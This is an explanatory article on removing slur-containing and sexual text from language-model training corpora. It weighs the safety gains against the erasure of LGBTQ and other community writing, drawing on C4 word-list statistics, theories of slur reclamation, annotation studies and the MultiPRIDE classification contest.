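# Removing text that contains slurs from AI training data: safety gain and the erasure of communities

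## What is filtered out of training text, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow the words it is given. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, which usually comes mostly from the public web. Developers usually run these web pages through a series of filters, some of which remove hateful, obscene or pornographic text, often by looking for slurs and sexual words.

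Hateful people and pornographers share this vocabulary with many others. Gay men, drag performers, sex educators and sex workers use the same words, often about themselves, so a filter that removes pages for their vocabulary removes these groups' pages too. Since at least 2021, researchers have argued over how much safer this filtering makes a model and whether the added safety justifies the loss.

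### How web pages become a corpus

Training text is usually drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) report in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that it produces about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, most of it useless as prose, such as menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. Most filtering therefore removes unusable text and is unrelated to harm.

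*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), describes a fairly typical filtering sequence. Software strips out each page's menus and code and keeps the running text. An address filter drops known malicious sites, and a language classifier keeps only pages that are confidently English or Chinese. The harm filter, a classifier for "sensitive content", runs next. The developers then reduce near-duplicate pages to a single copy, and two more models score the remaining pages for quality.

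Other developers block whole sites. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a pipeline for a small German-first model that runs the steps needing the least compute early, so that the more demanding ones have less to process. The first step removes sites by web address, using a public blocklist whose categories include adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Adult sites are therefore removed before any filter examines their text. The pipeline also uses rules and lists to remove profane pages.

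Harm filters can account for a tiny part of what is removed. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with roughly 255 billion web documents. Filters that match words in a page's address removed 2.3 billion of them, or 0.9%. Length filters removed 103.4 billion, about 40%, and all the rule-based steps together removed 76%. A developer discarding that much will hardly notice one percent, though the people who wrote those pages might. If a community writes one web page in ten thousand, a filter could delete everything it ever wrote and shrink the corpus by only 0.01%.

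Training also continues after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues then trained their model on example answers, next on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Developers can use such later stages, called post-training, to make a model refuse or soften things it would otherwise write. Filtering the corpus acts earlier and affects what the model has a chance to learn.

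Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the approaches to harmful text into eight kinds. The ones that matter most here are:

- word lists, which remove text containing a banned word;
- toxicity classifiers, which score how hateful or offensive a text is likely to seem;
- blocklists of web addresses;
- quality filters, which drop pages that look too unlike Wikipedia, books or other trusted text;
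- in-house safety policies, which the reports mention but seldom spell out.

They found no mention of any such strategy for ten models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude. They also found that disclosure had worsened over time, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from a few openly published corpora.

### Four pages and two kinds of error

A slur is a word that conventionally demeans people for belonging to a group. A reclaimed slur is one that members of that group (the in-group) use among themselves to express pride or camaraderie. Community text is what members of a group write in their own vocabulary, which may include reclaimed slurs and frank sexual terms.

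The following four web pages are invented examples. The first is a forum post that calls gay men the f-slur and tells them to get out of town. The second is a drag performer's routine, posted on a bar's website, in which she greets the audience as "my beautiful f-slurs" and makes fun of her own wig. The third is a safer-sex guide from a gay men's health charity, which names sex acts plainly because vague advice would be useless. The fourth is an advertisement for a pornographic site, in which the author has replaced letters with digits to get past filters.

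A filter that looks for the f-word and a few dozen sexual terms removes the forum post, as its designers hoped, but it also removes the drag routine and the health guide. These last two are false positives, acceptable pages that the filter marks as harmful. The advertisement gets through, which makes it a false negative, a harmful page that the filter misses. A hateful post can also get through if its author avoids slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) make this point about innuendo and microaggressions, the small everyday slights that contain no "bad" word.

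Whether the drag routine is a false positive depends on what the filter is for. Removing it was a mistake if the aim is to remove hatred, but correct if the aim is to keep the f-word out of the model's training data. People who quote error rates in this dispute have sometimes not agreed on what counts as an error. Checking who wrote the page can't easily settle the matter either. Dodge and colleagues note that the same slur is less offensive when an in-group speaker uses it, but they consider working out a web author's identity infeasible and ethically questionable.

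### The case for removal

The argument for removing this text starts from the fact that models trained to continue text reproduce its patterns, including the offensive ones. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is better known in this debate for attacking crude filters, but it also gives one of the fuller accounts of the resulting harm. It cites experiments in which models such as GPT-3 produced highly toxic sentences from non-toxic prompts. According to the paper, such text psychologically harms readers who belong to the insulted group and reinforces other readers' prejudices, which can lead to discrimination and even violence. Some of it also ends up on the web, where developers collect it for later training data.

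This problem is worse for a chatbot because its developer, unlike a drag performer in a bar, doesn't know who the audience is. Users include children and the people whom slurs target. A gay teenager who wants help with an essay hasn't agreed to hear the f-slur from a machine, even if people used it affectionately in the training text. A model also belongs to no in-group, so even if it learned the reclaimed use perfectly, it would have no standing to speak that way.

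Training pools are also too large to check by hand. Someone who judged one page per second, without sleep, would need about 8,000 years to get through the Olmo 3 pool. Developers therefore have to use automatic filters, all of which make mistakes. Since text is abundant, a developer can argue that losing a good page does almost no harm, while keeping a vile one might do a user a good deal of harm, so a filter that removes too much is the prudent choice.

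Developers who give a reason for filtering tend to cite safety, and only briefly. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the report on Google's Gemma models, which describes filtering pretraining text "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". The Gemini team refers to safety filtering based on its own policies.

The best-known word list entered the field when Raffel and colleagues at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from the April 2019 crawl to train a model called T5. They wanted T5 to do well at classifying and summarising text, answering questions and translating. Their paper groups offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", and does not give protecting users as a reason for removing it. The rule that deletes any page containing a listed word appears between a rule about very short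 pages and a rule about Javascript warnings.

In a test of whether cleaning helped, a model trained on the unfiltered version of the corpus did worse on every task. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 71.36 to 68.04, and its English-to-German translation score fell from 26.98 to 26.55. But the unfiltered version dropped all the cleaning rules, including the removal of duplicates and broken text, so the experiment does not show whether the word list helped, hurt or had no effect.

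Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports a July 2022 interview in which an engineer who helped create C4 described a team of nine with no "dataset person", short of time and reluctant to impose its own views about good web content. The engineer said Google would not let the team release an exclusion list of its own. The engineer called using a ready-made public list "the best bad option" and said the loss of pages by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is a weaker defence than the safety argument, but it is probably closer to how such choices get made.

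### The erasure argument

Bender and colleagues treat the word list as the last in a series of steps that each reduce the amount of text from the same groups. First, internet access is uneven. Harassment then drives people off the large platforms, and Bender and colleagues cite documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Some people leave for their own blogs and forums, but these sites have fewer incoming links, so a crawler is less likely to find them.

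"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the word list that filters C4 as its example. The list has about 400 entries, overwhelmingly words to do with sex, plus a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. The paper grants that filtering with this list may be effective against pornography and some kinds of hate speech. But the list also contains "twink", gay slang for a slim, young-looking man, and the paper concludes that suppressing such words will weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, an observation it credits to William Agnew, a researcher with the group Queer in AI. A corpus without those spaces lacks the text in which people reclaim slurs and describe themselves in a positive light.

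Filtering by word list can do more harm than the loss of pages alone, because its two kinds of error combine. The filter often keeps hostile writing about gay people because it contains no listed word, and often removes affectionate writing by gay people because it does contain one. This could leave a model with a worse picture of gay people than no filter would.

In 2021, this was a prediction based on reading the list. Bender and colleagues did not count deleted pages or train any models. Later that year, Dodge and colleagues, including Agnew, examined a sample of the pages that the list removed and found that only 31% were largely sexual. They recommended against using such lists on web text at all.

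The argument has since spread beyond those two papers. USC Viterbi's *Busting Anti-Queer Bias in Text Prediction* (2022) describes how a model trained on little text from queer people can end up treating queer language as obscene. The queer magazine Autostraddle objected similarly to the AI assistant Copilot, whose designers had blocked the word "queer" even though people have long used it as an affirming name for themselves. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) extends the criticism from word lists to newer filters and to the guardrails that screen text once a model is in use. It argues that they shape "whose identities, perspectives, and experiences remain visible".

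Bender and colleagues would avoid the 8,000 years of reading by building smaller corpora. They want developers to choose what goes into a corpus instead of collecting everything and weeding it afterwards, and to collect only as much as they can document. This is a serious proposal, but the big developers have not adopted it. Even Olmo 3, a small project by commercial standards, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its pretraining stage alone. Anyone who accepts corpora of that size also accepts some automatic filtering, so the remaining dispute is about which filters to use and how aggressively to apply them.

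### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about filtering tend to mix up three questions: what the filters remove, how the removal affects a model, and who has the right to choose. Evidence on one question does not settle the others.

Researchers can count what filters remove if the developer has published the corpus, but it is still easy to blame the wrong filter. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, looked at Dolma, an open corpus that went through both toxicity and quality filters. It tested whether the filters' scores correlated with how well a model trained on Dolma could predict sentences containing the slang. The toxicity score showed no significant correlation, but the model was worse at predicting sentences that the quality filter rated low. *SLAyiNG* suggests that quality filters may do more harm than toxicity filters, even though they weren't designed to target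 slurs. If so, a developer could stop using word lists and still lose the same text. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and informal sentences may simply be harder to predict.

How removal affects a model is harder to establish. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on text from and about minorities a "direct consequence" of deleting such text, which is plausible, but they did not train a model to check. A model might learn enough from the remaining pages, or post-training might correct the problem. The safety gain also needs testing, because a model can learn contempt from pages without slurs. The clean test is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare how they behave.

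Even if all those experiments were done, someone would still have to decide how much of a group's own speech to give up for a given reduction in abuse, and whether the group should have a say. For C4, that decision relied on *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company Shutterstock created to keep its search suggestions clean. The company admits that the contents are subjective. It chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That is a sensible question for a search box, but Google's engineers used the resulting list to decide which pages a language model could learn from. In *Ethics Whitepaper*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) argue that people with different lived experiences will make different choices about data, and that developers should involve affected communities before development starts,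 while they can still object.

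## Why the same slur can insult or affirm

A drag performer may greet a crowd with the same f-slur that a stranger shouts from a passing car, and a filter would receive the same letters in both cases. Philosophers of language disagree about what makes the two uses different. Each of their main explanations has implications for what information a filter would need to keep the greeting and remove the abuse.

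### Reclaiming as echo

In 2014 the philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed that people who reclaim a slur are echoing the bigots who use it, which means repeating someone else's thought while showing their own attitude toward it. Irony works the same way. A walker who says "lovely weather" in a downpour repeats the forecast to mock it.

In Bianchi's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom. Al says he is sure that Tom is an f-word. As Jusińska (2021) explains in *Slur Reclamation*, Al is asserting that Tom is gay, but he only echoes the contempt that usually comes with the word, and Bob can tell that Al rejects it.

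Bob can tell mainly because he knows that Al is gay. Bianchi uses this to explain why outsiders usually can't use the word in the same way. A straight colleague may despise homophobia as much as Al does, but can't make that obvious, especially to someone who overhears. Bianchi allows exceptions where the setting makes the speaker's attitude clear, as when academics began to write about "queer theory" with the gay community's approval.

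A filter built on this account would have to detect the writer's distance from the insult. Speakers signal that distance through tone of voice, facial expression and shared history, little of which appears on a web page. In a crawled chat log, Al's sentence is identical to one a homophobic colleague might have written.

Some reclaimed uses are easier to recognise than others. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, separates friendly banter, which has no political aim, from deliberate reclamation by activists and artists. Her example of the latter is a 1990 text that calls "queer" "a sly and ironic weapon we can steal from the homophobe's hands". A filter that looks for signs of reclamation will probably keep texts like this one, which explain their use of the word, but remove banter between friends, which doesn't.

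### Pride and camaraderie

In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), the philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation, which she calls pride reclamation and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word publicly, with pride, and present it as a fitting name for themselves. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the word with one another to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they do not offer it to anyone else. Jeshion's examples are the n-word and the b-word.

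Irony matters much less in pride reclamation. People who marched under the word "queer" meant it sincerely. Some were also mocking bigots, but they didn't have to be. According to Jeshion, insular reclamation does begin with irony, but repeated use turns the word into a conventional sign of fellowship.

The two varieties also differ in who may use the word afterwards. The group tacitly allowed everyone else to use "queer" by adopting it as its own label. Outsiders have no such permission in insular reclamation, because the word expresses a shared experience of discrimination that they haven't had.

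Jeshion argues that the word itself changes meaning in stages. Some speakers use it in a new way, others imitate them, and eventually the new use becomes a convention, which may replace the old one or coexist with it for a long time. Jusińska traces this change in "queer", which was a leading slur for gay and trans people when activists adopted it in the 1980s and early 1990s as a radical label for everyone outside sexual and gender norms. Television then made it a fashionable synonym for "gay", and today most people use it as an umbrella term, though the insult never disappeared. The word can have any of these meanings on web pages from different decades.

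If Jeshion is right, filtering "queer" is partly an ordinary problem of telling word senses apart, like deciding whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside. The surrounding words usually help identify the sense, and the author's identity matters little. For a word that has undergone insular reclamation, filtering would also require knowing who wrote the text.

Jusińska argues that the two accounts fit together, because echoing explains how people first use a slur in a new way, and the slur's meaning changes if enough of them do it. Bianchi accepts that "gay" and "queer" have already been through this process. The combined view seems the most plausible, and it means no single rule will suit every slur.

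Even knowing who wrote a slur would not always be enough to tell whether it insults or affirms. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, present cases in which outsiders reclaim a slur under special circumstances. Members of a targeted group can also use slurs against one another, and Bianchi notes that they often do so to punish people who don't behave as the group expects.

### Slurs as prohibited words

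Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that using a slur offends because it breaks a prohibition people have placed on the word, not because of what the word means. Bianchi describes the policy they draw from this as "silentist": people should avoid even mentioning a slur until its power to offend has faded.

A filter could enforce prohibition just by matching the word's spelling. Prohibition is therefore the closest philosophical counterpart to the word list that Google's engineers applied to C4, although Anderson and Lepore were writing about how people should speak, not about what text a model should be trained on.

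Lepore later tied the offence even more closely to the form of the word. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022) summarises a lecture that traces the offence to bad associations triggered by a slur's sound or spelling. In a book, Lepore and Una Stojnić argue that harmless words that merely sound like slurs are hard to explain with theories based on meaning. They also argue that any meaning one assigns to a slur is too specific to cover all the ways people use it as a weapon. Jeshion (2025) responds to the book in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*.

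Prohibition explains well why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks. Bianchi cites experiments in which people judged a speaker who reported someone else's slur as less offensive than a speaker who used it, but still somewhat offensive. Prohibition explains reclamation less well. If slurs offend because they break a ban, it's unclear why members of the targeted group may use them, or why doing so brings them closer together. Anderson has since proposed an account that makes the speaker's community important again. It is based on communities of practice, which are roughly groups with shared habits of speech.

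### Can members of the group tell from the text?

People whose communities have reclaimed a slur should be best placed to recognise reclamation from the words alone. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) gave 21 such people 300 social media posts, 100 each containing the f-word, the b-word and the n-word. Each annotator judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for under-represented people in AI research, and interviewed seven of them.

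The annotators had more to choose from than insult and affirmation. In 2020 Kurrek and colleagues had sorted slurs on Reddit into derogatory, reclaimed and counter-speech uses, where counter-speech means answering abuse. Chance and colleagues combined this taxonomy with finer categories from later work on queer authors. Their annotators assigned a main context 1,760 times, with several people labelling each post:

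| Main context of the slur | Labels |
|---|---|
| Discussion of identity | 424 |
| Sexualisation | 382 |
| New or altered sense of the word | 356 |
| Discussion of the slur itself | 187 |
| Quotation | 143 |
| Sarcasm | 108 |
| Recollection | 100 |
| Counter-speech | 60 |

Nearly a fifth of the labels were for posts that quoted or discussed a slur. These proportions can't be applied to the web as a whole, because the researchers chose posts that an automatic classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic.

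To measure how far the annotators agreed, Chance and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance predicts. If half of all answers to a question are "yes", two answers paired at random will differ about 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.2 would then mean that two people's answers about the same item differed about 40% of the time. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

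| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom does the slur target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| What is the secondary context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Flag as hate speech if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
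| Flag as hate speech if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The highest agreement figure is 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. Even on that question, the label totals imply that two annotators would have disagreed on roughly three posts in ten. Annotators agreed least on reclamation, leaving aside the optional question and two of the n-word results, and merging its two types into a single "reclaimed" label barely improved agreement.

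The reclamation question may have been a poor one. Jeshion's distinction describes what happens to a word over decades, while Chance and colleagues asked annotators to find it in single posts. Some annotators said they couldn't tell pride from camaraderie, or couldn't imagine any reclaimed reading of the post in front of them. The low scores on this question are therefore weak evidence about reclamation. Wording is a less likely explanation for the scores on derogatory use, because that was a plain yes-or-no question.

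Chance and colleagues also asked for two verdicts on every post, one supposing that the author belonged to the targeted group and one supposing that the author didn't. For the f-word, annotators wanted the post flagged as hate speech in 29% of their answers when they imagined an in-group author and in 56% when they imagined an outsider. The figures rose from 24% to 54% for the n-word and from 41% to 56% for the b-word. Since the text was the same both times, the whole difference comes from a fact that the text did not supply. Asking the two questions together may have prompted people to give different answers, but an effect this large is unlikely to be only that. (Scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, were closer overall to the verdicts for outsiders.)

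The interviews suggest some reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging to cisgender gay men, so "in-group" was the wrong description of their relation to it. Another thought that harm came from intent and that "any word really" could carry it. Annotators also differed in background knowledge. Two gave opposite labels to a post in which the b-word came with a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

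This study is small and its participants are unusual, since people in AI networks are likely to be highly educated and to know a lot about content moderation. Chance and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply more widely. They gave the annotators no training, which may have lowered agreement. The paper's recruitment section also lists nine people for the f-word and six for the b-word, but the analysis uses six for the f-word and nine for the b-word, which matches the label totals. These problems have little effect on the comparison between imagined authors, but they mean the exact alphas deserve little weight. If the disagreement is real, it also complicates any plan to let "the community" decide.

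### Can software tell?

Nineteen teams competed in MultiPRIDE, a contest held in early 2026 as part of EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. They built systems to decide whether LGBTQ-related terms in 4,983 social media texts were reclaimed (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five native speakers labelled each text, and the majority decided the label.

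The organisers scored systems by macro F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for reclaimed texts and one for texts that are not reclaimed. The F1 score for reclaimed texts combines the share of a system's "reclaimed" labels that are correct with the share of reclaimed texts that it finds.

| Language | Texts | Reclaimed | Annotators' alpha | Best score, text only | Best score, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
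| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 | none available |

Some of the excellent Italian score probably comes from memorising vocabulary. In the Italian test set, a scrambled spelling of the local counterpart of the f-word appeared only in reclaimed texts. The word "trans", which is not a slur, appeared in 456 texts, of which only five were reclaimed. A system could do well by learning these two facts. The organisers had also searched for texts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may have learned to spot those cues, which the drag performer joking about her wig might never use.

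*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.62 for classifying English texts as reclaimed or not, but its system did poorly on the reclaimed ones. The system's F1 was 0.93 on texts that weren't reclaimed and only 0.31 on those that were. It missed two-thirds of the reclaimed texts, and 70% of the texts it labeled reclaimed were not. Over 90% of the English texts were not reclaimed, so a system that never answered "reclaimed" would still average about 0.48.

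The winning English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since superseded, so a current model might well do better. But even a perfect score would not necessarily show that a system can recognise reclamation, because some of the labels are questionable. In one of the organisers' examples, the writer uses a slur for trans people only when talking about car repairs, because trans and drag people are "too fabulous to have their descriptions abbreviated". The majority labelled this as reclaimed, although the writer is explaining why they won't call anyone by the word.

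MultiPRIDE also tested whether knowing more about the author helps, by letting teams use authors' profile biographies for Italian and Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues expected these to help a lot. Yet scores were lower with biographies in 15 of the 24 cases where the same team, or the organisers' baseline, entered versions with and without them, and no gain was much above 0.03. Two teams blamed the biographies, many of which said things like "Music lover" or "Madrid". One Spanish speaker cheerfully applied a slur to themselves, saying they had woken up more of one than on other days, but their biography gave only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia.

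### The cost of guessing who is queer

A team could go further and infer the author's identity, as Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) did for the contest in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to classify from each post and biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ community or stand in solidarity with it. They then trained a second model to reproduce these labels and fed what that model had learned into their reclamation detector.

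The detector did no better than a simpler one. In development tests it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while the simpler one scored 0.90 and 0.67, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. One reason is that an author's affiliation does not reliably show whether they are reclaiming a slur. DeepSeek judged 430 of the Italian authors to be affiliated, but only 207 of the posts were reclaimed, so more than half of the posts by "affiliated" authors must have used the term in some other way.

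Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the danger of stereotyping. They used the labels only for training and did not report on individuals. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all, because it "supports surveillance infrastructure". Their objection is stronger for a pretraining corpus, because a developer who labelled authors across billions of pages would create a register of people classified as queer, most of whom would never know they were in it. A leak or a government demand could expose them, including those who had been misclassified. Bianchi cites a December 2020 count by ILGA, the international LGBTI federation, in which 69 states still criminalised consensual same-sex activity and six UN members punished it with death.

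The MultiPRIDE results give very little support to the argument that such guesses improve filtering so much that the benefit to queer writers justifies some risk.

### What a filter can read from the page

A filter can often tell how a word is being used without knowing who wrote it. The text usually shows that a British writer means cigarettes, that a historian is quoting a slur, or that a charity is explaining safer sex. It also shows open hostility, as in the hateful forum post described earlier. In Chance and colleagues' sample, the 25 posts that contained more than one of the three slurs received "derogatory" labels more often than the sample overall (75% against 58%), so several slurs in one post are a useful but unreliable sign of derogatory use.

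Slurs should also be easier to interpret on web pages than in social media posts, because a whole page gives more context than a sentence or two. A reader who doesn't know the drag performer could work out from the rest of her routine what she meant by the f-word. Neither MultiPRIDE nor Chance and colleagues tested whole pages, so their results may make the task look harder than it is for a corpus filter.

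If Al's remark about Tom appeared alone in a chat log, even a perfect classifier could not determine whether it was affectionate. That depends on who Al is and what Bob knows about him, and the log contains neither fact. For text like this, a developer has to decide in advance whether to risk keeping some abuse or deleting some affectionate talk between friends.

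## Word lists: how one match removes a page

A word list ignores context, so it removes a drag routine that uses a slur along with a hateful forum post. The method takes little computation, and outsiders have been able to measure its effects because anyone with a copy of the list can rerun it.

### From a search box to a training corpus

Shutterstock made its *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) for search suggestions and first published it as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The licence lets anyone reuse the list. Shutterstock also invited the public to add words and suggested using the list to spice up a game of Scrabble. It covers 28 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon.

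A mistaken match does little harm when the list is used to filter search suggestions. "Nude" is on the list, so a customer looking for paintings of nudes may not see the word suggested and has to finish typing it. Under C4's rule, a single use of "nude" would remove an entire 10,000-word history of painting.

Any one of the list's 400-odd English entries is enough to remove a page. The entries Dodge and colleagues mention include "porn", "sex", the f-word and a form of the n-word that Black speakers have reclaimed. A page that uses "sex" once in a clinical sense is therefore removed just as a page full of slurs is. Orr gives examples of birds, plants and other organisms that the list would erase from C4 because their names match its entries.

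The filter also let things through. Orr cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in C4, although the word is on the list. Somebody may have added it after Google's engineers copied the list.

The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model trained on C4. T5 splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and Google's engineers built the English part from pages that had already been filtered. The vocabulary has no entry for "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

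### Why long pages are more likely to go

Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the word-list step, so the effect of the list is a matter of subtraction.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| After the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

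The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged somewhere between about 1,300 and 1,500 tokens, a range that reflects rounding in the published totals. All 30 million removed pages had passed C4's other filters, which cut the crawl from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million. Those filters were designed to find running English prose, so the removed pages were mostly that.

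Removed pages were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. Some of this follows from the one-match rule itself. Suppose that every token has the same small chance, $q$, of being a listed word, regardless of the tokens around it. Each token is then harmless with probability $1-q$, and a page of $n$ tokens survives only if all of them are harmless, which has probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of removal is

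$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If one token in 5,000 is a listed word, a page of 427 tokens has an 8% chance of removal and a page of 1,400 tokens has a 24% chance. This rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured $q$ for C4, but it is plausible. Before the list was applied, the average page had 500 tokens. At this rate, a page of that length has just under a 10% chance of removal, which is close to the 7.6% of pages the list actually removed.

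People who write frankly about sex, or who greet their friends with a reclaimed slur, use listed words more often than that. The last column below uses an assumed rate five times as high.

| Length of page | One listed word per 5,000 tokens | One listed word per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 427 tokens | 8% | 35% |
| 1,400 tokens | 24% | 75% |
| 5,000 tokens | 63% | 99% |

At the higher rate, a short post still has a fair chance of getting into the corpus, while a long memoir has almost none. Interviews, court judgments and forum threads are at risk for the same reason.

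In real text, listed words cluster. A pornographic page may contain fifty of them and the next hundred pages none, so the rule removes fewer ordinary pages than the formula suggests. Some removed pages may also have been long because of their genre, such as erotic stories. The totals can't separate these causes. But a longer text always has more chances to contain a match, and no amount of harmless text can cancel one.

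### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The software gave most weight to words that were frequent on a page but rare across the sample, so pages about the same subject tended to be grouped together. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

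If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the 30 million removed pages belonged to largely sexual clusters and about 21 million did not. Some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was supposed to catch, so not all of the 21 million pages were harmless. A cluster's label describes its general subject and may not fit every page. Still, a filter whose entries are overwhelmingly about sex removed mostly pages that were not primarily about sex, a poor result even by the standards of the people who chose it.

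Dodge and colleagues then asked which groups' names appeared unusually often on removed pages. They searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a term $t$ and removal $r$,

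$$\mathrm{PMI}(t, r) = \log \frac{P(t, r)}{P(t)\,P(r)} = \log \frac{P(r \mid t)}{P(r)}$$

The second form compares the removal rate among pages that mention the term with the rate among all pages. If the list removed 15.2% of the pages containing some word, twice the overall rate of 7.6%, the ratio would be 2 and the PMI, in base 2, would be 1. A PMI of zero means that pages with the word are removed at the overall rate, and a negative PMI means that they are removed less often.

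Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, including "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". Racial and ethnic terms scored lower. C4's makers were presumably not trying to remove straight people, so the high value for "heterosexual" suggests that much of the effect comes from subject matter, since pages that discuss anyone's sexuality are likely to contain a word like "sex". The filter still affects gay writers more, because a page about a gay couple will often say that they are gay, while straight people seldom need the word "heterosexual" to write about their marriages.

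PMI also makes no allowance for page length. A long page is more likely to mention any given group and more likely to contain a listed word, so some positive association would appear even if the list treated every group alike. The differences between terms are better evidence than the values themselves. (The list hit dialect too: Dodge and colleagues report the removal of 42% of pages classed as African American English, and Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted a fall of 37%.)

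### Fifty pages that mention "gay" or "lesbian"

Pornographers use "lesbian" and "gay" as category names, so a high PMI doesn't show that the removals were mistakes. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned the two words. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

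Most of the pages the list removed for the words "lesbian" and "gay" were the kind of text it was meant to remove, rather than pages such as coming-out stories and wedding announcements. Of the removed pages, 78% of those for "lesbian" and 64% of those for "gay" were offensive or sexual. Critics of word lists can point out that the other 22% and 36% were removed in error.

The sample is also very small. Dodge and colleagues don't make clear whether they read 50 pages in all or 50 for each word, although the percentages fit 50 for each (11 and 18 pages). Even with 50 for each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and about 24% to 50% for "gay", so the gap between the two words could easily be due to chance.

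The check may also understate the loss, because it classes any sexual page as "offensive or sexual." A safer-sex guide that names sex acts could be grouped with pornography. The drag routine could also fall in that category if the reader took the f-word as offensive. Community text often uses this vocabulary, so the 22% and 36% mostly cover pages that discuss gay people in fairly polite language. Nobody has published a comparable count of the frank pages that gay people would have wanted to keep.

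### A list aimed at hatred

The Shutterstock list is mainly about sex, so a different list might avoid some of its failures. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared it with one based on Hatebase, a database of hate-speech terms. They ran both lists on sentences from the August 2024 Common Crawl that mentioned real people, and flagged individual sentences instead of whole pages.

The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group of people, while the Hatebase list removed between 0.4% and 0.9%. Their most frequent matches were also quite different:

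| List | Five most frequent matches |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock | "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass", "nude" |
| Hatebase | "slave", "married to", "blacks", a slur for lesbians (in the plural), "of white" |

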